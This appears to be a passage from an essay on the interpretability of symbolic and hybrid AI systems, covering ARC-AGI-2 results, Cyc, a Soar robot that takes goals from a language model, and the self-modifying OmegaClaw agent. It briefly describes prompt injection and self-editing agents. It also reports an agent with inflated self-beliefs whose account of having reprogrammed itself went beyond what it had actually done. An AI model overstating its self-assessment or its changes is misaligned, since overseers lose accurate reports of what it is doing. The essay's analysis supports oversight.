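OpenCog's best-known use is probably in Sophia, the humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics. Goertzel, OpenCog's main designer, worked on Sophia. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he recalls telling people that the robot ran several interesting AI subsystems but was less savvy and self-aware than it seemed in public, though many of them ignored him. OpenCog's project page also mentions genomics, which is evidence that people tried the software there but not that it worked well. These uses provide little evidence about Hyperon, which *OpenCog Hyperon* describes as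 mostly a new system written from the ground up.

Comparing these systems directly with language models would require scores for both on the same test. Neither Soar nor OpenCog seems to have a well-known score on any benchmark also used for language models, although there may be little-known results. Such a score would be hard to interpret anyway. Soar can't solve any problem until somebody gives it a program, so the score would mostly measure the rules written for the test. The nearest substitute is a recent symbolic program, unrelated to either architecture, that has been tested on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2.

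### What ARC-AGI-2 asks

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule has turned the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out the framed part of the picture, resize the coloured shapes, and put each one into its matching hole.

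Each puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules into a program in advance. The puzzles are a fairly favorable test for a symbolic system, because the grids already consist of discrete symbols and the system doesn't need to interpret camera images. It also needs no language and no facts about the world beyond basic ideas such as counting and objects that keep existing.

Chollet and colleagues tested the puzzles on 407 members of the public. Each puzzle in the final sets was solved by at least two people, and participants solved 66% of the test grids they tried. The best language models in the first score table, from May 2025, got 3.0%. Icecuber, a symbolic program that won the first contest on an earlier version of the test in 2020, got 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

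### AlexNot and GPT-6 Astra

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. Case and Danger built it to find out how far symbolic reasoning alone can get on ARC-AGI-2. For each puzzle, AlexNot searches for a short program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second.

Suppose that in every pair, all the red cells turn blue. The program "recolour red as blue" reproduces the pairs in a few words. A program that lists the colour of every cell also reproduces them, but it is about as long as the grids and useless for a new grid. AlexNot therefore prefers programs that compress the examples. It finds them by evolutionary search, much as MOSES did, with hand-written pattern-matchers to guide it. It keeps a range of candidate programs along with its best one.

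Case and Danger report that AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public set of puzzles and uses 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. They also combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Set of puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | 24.0% | Private | $0.20 |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard | Not given |
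| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | Not named beside the score | Not given |

The NVARC figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the contest, and the Astra figure comes from OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*. The puzzle sets may differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. AlexNot's score is close to the 12.64% that came third in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third-place system, which retrains itself during the test, as heavily engineered. But that system was tested on private puzzles, whereas AlexNot's developers could look at the public ones while they worked. Chollet and colleagues matched the sets by how hard people find them, which doesn't guarantee that they are equally hard for a program.

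None of these doubts comes close to explaining the difference between 13% and 95%. The best neural network is about seven times as likely as AlexNot to solve an unfamiliar puzzle of this kind, and few people would choose AlexNot for that job just because it is easier to read. The gap also opened quickly, since less than a year and a half earlier language models scored 3%.

One test doesn't show what either kind of system can do in general, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no test of general intelligence is widely accepted. A hospital robot doesn't need to solve grid puzzles, and a few explicit rules may be enough for a narrow job such as keeping a throttle below its maximum.

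Astra's method also makes the contrast between hand-built systems and language models less clear. On a newer test made of small interactive games, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone who learns the shorthand can read the rules, but they may be incomplete, as a chain of thought may be.

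### What it costs to write knowledge by hand

AlexNot needs only a few basic concepts because the puzzles require little knowledge. A household robot needs thousands of facts, such as that milk goes in the fridge and that knives are sharp. Cyc is the longest-running attempt to write down knowledge like this. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in Texas in 1984, and his company, Cycorp, took it over in the 1990s. His staff wrote common-sense facts in formal logic, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. They planned to continue until Cyc had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

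In 1986 Lenat thought this would take at least 250,000 rules. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc held roughly 30 million assertions (facts and rules) and had taken about 2,000 person-years of work, though other accounts give lower estimates. Cycorp sold the system for specialised jobs, such as answering medical researchers' questions about patient records at the Cleveland Clinic, but Cyc never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading.

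Cyc shows that writing common sense by hand is extremely slow, and that even tens of millions of assertions may not be enough. A safety reviewer who spent ten seconds on each assertion and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to read 30 million of them once, without considering how any two interact.

### The case for small symbolic programs

Case and Danger present AlexNot as a demonstration that symbolic reasoning can supply things that neural networks lack. AlexNot learns each rule from a handful of examples, and its reasoning is, in their words, "100% human-readable". They don't think the field should go back to purely symbolic AI.

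Running AlexNot on one puzzle costs less than a single token written by Astra, at OpenAI's price of $50 per million tokens. This compares a computing cost with a price, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. The low cost also matters for safety, because a developer could run AlexNot on a million test puzzles for about $35. It also lets people run the system on their own computers, without depending on the company that owns a large model.

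The claim about readability is convincing for a single puzzle. The program AlexNot finds is the one that produces the answer, so it is faithful as well as readable, and someone who has read it can work out what it will do to any other grid. But AlexNot fails on nearly 87% of the puzzles in the public set, and a program can reproduce every example and still follow the wrong rule. Someone who reads the program alongside the puzzle has a good chance of noticing the mistake. This advantage would probably shrink if the programs had to be thousands of lines long.

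NVARC scored 24.0% on its own and 31.53% with AlexNot, which supports using both methods. The evidence is weaker than the difference in scores suggests, because the two scores may come from different puzzles.

### A Soar robot that asks a language model for goals

A language model can supply in seconds the sort of everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff wrote by hand. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot in which Soar still chooses the actions, while a language model translates what people say into symbols, supplies general knowledge, and translates the Soar agent's symbols back into language.

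Laird, Wray, Kirk and their colleagues have worked on this combination for several years. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated office robot that learned from a language model, instruction and its own experience. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) shows how a language model turned a plain description of a problem into a partly formal one that an existing reasoning system could use to solve the problem.

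The 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives the clearest numbers. A simulated robot with one arm had to tidy a kitchen, put away groceries and clear an office desk. The tasks involved 58 different objects, and the robot had to find out where each one belonged. For a mug in the dish rack, it worked like this:

1. The agent fills in a template with a description of the mug and its position, and asks GPT-3 what the goal should be. It collects several likely answers.
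2. It checks each answer in three ways. It has to understand the words, see the objects they refer to, and be able to do what the goal requires.
3. If an answer fails, the agent tells the model why, for example "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and gets new answers.
4. GPT-4 picks the most reasonable of the remaining goals by giving its number in a list.
5. In the version with human oversight, the agent asks the user whether the goal is right. The user answers yes or no, and has to write a goal only after rejecting every candidate.
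6. The agent plans how to reach the goal, carries out the plan, and learns rules for doing it again.

Kirk and colleagues scored each run by the share of objects that ended up where the user wanted them. Without human help, the robot placed 77–94% of objects correctly, depending on the task. An earlier version, without the checks and the GPT-4 selection, placed 35–66% correctly. With a person confirming the goals, the new version reached 100%, and the person supplied 52–68% fewer words than before. When the robot repeated a task, it completed it fully without asking the model or the person.

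This is strong evidence that a language model can greatly reduce the work of writing knowledge by hand, at least for tidying up. The experiment took place in a simulator, and a misplaced mug is a mild kind of failure. It also shows that different steps of one system can differ a lot in how easy they are to check:

| Step | Readable | Faithful | Predictable | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 suggests goals | The goals are, but not why it suggested them | Yes, once the agent adopts a goal | No | No |
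| The agent checks them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the camera labels are right | Probably, for these three checks |
| GPT-4 picks one | Only the number it gives | The number is, but it gives no reason | No | No |
| The user confirms it | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Soar plans and acts | Yes | Yes, for the choice of action | Often, one decision at a time | Some properties, until the agent learns a new rule |

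The least predictable steps come first, and the language model's output has to become an explicit goal before the robot moves, so a reviewer can stop the process at that point and read the goal. In the next system, a language model controls the process throughout.

### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw, the agent partly written in MeTTa that can edit its own code, runs continuously and can search the web, write files and send messages. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core*, the description of its code, says that the agent produces "auditable proof trails" for its reasoning. It also gives the length of the core as about 200 lines of MeTTa, which a person could read in an afternoon.

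Those lines run a loop. Each round sends the language model the latest messages, some of the agent's memory and a list of skills, and the model selects which skills to use. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the software company Fetch.ai, explains that a programmer adds a skill by writing a Python function, adding a MeTTa rule that calls it, and describing it in one line of English. The model uses that description to select skills, so a misleading one could change what the agent does even if all the code is correct.

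Two of the skills are logic engines. One uses PLN, the probabilistic logic from OpenCog Classic, and the other uses a similar system called Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL). According to the guide, the language model orchestrates these engines, so it can influence which questions they receive and whether their answers have any effect.

The agent stores its settings as rules of the form `(= (name) value)` in its own AtomSpace, in the same way as the robot arm's speed limit in the earlier MeTTa example. One setting is the number of rounds the agent may run after a message, which is 50 by default. A program can change this limit as easily as the speed limit. ASI Alliance warns that OmegaClaw can change its "skills, memory, and operational logic" while it runs, depending on its permissions. ASI Alliance also warns of prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message contains hidden instructions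 that the model follows, and advises users to isolate the agent and give it as few permissions as possible.

| Step | Readable | Faithful | Predictable | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MeTTa loop starts a round | Yes | Yes, for what the loop does | Only up to the model's reply | Some properties, while the code stays the same |
| The model chooses skills | The choice is, and so are any reasons it writes | The reasons only partly | No | No |
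| A logic engine draws a conclusion | Yes, if someone keeps the trail | Yes for the conclusion, but the model may ignore it | Yes, given the premises and the steps | Each step, but not the premises |
| A skill acts on the computer | Its code is | Yes | It depends on what the model asks for | Limits imposed from outside can be |

OmegaClaw has less between its language model and the outside world than the Soar robot does. Goertzel describes the symbolic part as "thin but real" and says it doesn't yet have sophisticated control over its inferences. He thinks even this much makes the agent noticeably different from an ordinary chatbot, but his evidence is conversations rather than measurements. Most of the agent's ability probably still comes from the language model.

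### An agent with false beliefs about itself

Goertzel describes a case in which readable symbols were wrong. A colleague asked an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick to check its beliefs about itself, and the agent stored seven of them explicitly. When another colleague, Kevin, challenged these beliefs, five turned out to be inflated, according to Goertzel and one of the agent's messages. In a later message, the agent wrote that Kevin had caught two of the seven and that its own check had caught none. Goertzel doesn't explain the difference. Either way, storing the beliefs explicitly hadn't made them true, and it took someone outside the system to find the errors.

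The agent suggested regular checks that compare its beliefs across different contexts, whether or not it has detected a problem. Goertzel had already written a mathematical paper on honesty with the help of language models, and he added this idea to it. The new result limits how much dishonesty can remain in a system, but only if

λθ > B

Here λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden errors that the checks expose, and B is a constant for the burden of honest repairs. If the checks expose nothing, θ is zero and no penalty is large enough to help. This fits the story well, but Goertzel calls the paper a quick AI-generated piece, so it is better read as a neat statement of the problem than as a solution.

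He writes in his subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly", but in the exchange he quotes, the agent writes that the new checks are finished but not yet running in its main loop. A developer would have to inspect the loop to find out which is right, which shouldn't take long in a 200-line program. The symbolic part is clearly useful here because developers don't have to rely on the language model's account.

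### When a symbolic check catches a false fact

Suppose the hospital robot has to put away a delivery that includes unopened insulin, which has to stay cold. It uses the same method as the kitchen robot, and the language model generates the goal of putting the insulin in the cupboard. The words are in the robot's vocabulary, it can see both the insulin and the cupboard, and its arm can lift the box. The goal passes all three checks because none of them tests whether the cupboard is a suitable place.

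A pharmacist asked to confirm the goal would catch the mistake, but a porter might not, especially after approving thirty sensible suggestions in a row. If the porter says yes, the robot stores the insulin in the cupboard and learns rules for doing so. At the next delivery, it follows those rules without consulting the model or a person. The insulin still gets warm, even though all the robot's rules are readable and accurately describe what it does.

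Correcting the stored goal may not fix this, because a chunk can outlast the recalled fact it was based on. The explainer could trace the learned rules back to the goal if recording was on, but it couldn't show that the goal came from a language model unless the builders had stored its source.

A programmer could instead stop the robot the first time by adding a rule that prohibits putting anything marked `^keep-cold yes` outside the fridge. The rule would work whatever the model suggested, as long as every arm movement goes through an operator. If the mark comes from the pharmacy's database, the robot has a source independent of the model that can override its suggestion. If the language model also supplies the marks, the same error that put insulin in the cupboard would probably leave it unmarked, and the rule would never apply.

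A proof trail has the same limitation, although it helps a reviewer more. Suppose a language model supplies PLN with the premise that all insulin is a dry powder, and the AtomSpace already holds the statement that 95% of dry powders keep well on a shelf. PLN's deduction formula gives a strength of 0.95 to the conclusion that insulin keeps well on a shelf. Every step is correct and anyone can recalculate it. A reviewer who knows that insulin is usually a liquid can find the bad premise in the trail, which would be much harder in the weights of a neural network. The trail won't reveal the error to a reviewer who doesn't know this, because the false conclusion follows validly from the premises. If the model also supplied the premise's confidence, that number may not represent any observations.

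A symbolic check is still useful when it tests a proposal against something the language model didn't supply, such as a sensor reading, a trusted database or a fixed limit on what the arm may do. Checks on grammar, types or known words stop the robot from acting on nonsense, and Kirk and colleagues' results show that such checks can make the robot far more useful, but they do little to catch plausible mistakes.

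Builders can also use the model only while they prepare the system. The model could write the goals and rules, experts could check them, and the builders could then disconnect the model before the robot starts work. The kitchen robot's perfect second attempt suggests that this can work for tasks it has already learned. The finished agent would be as open to inspection as any other Soar agent and would take much less work to build than one written entirely by hand, although people would still have to read everything the model wrote. But if a delivery contained a medicine that nobody had approved, the robot would have no rule for where to put it and would have to wait for a person.
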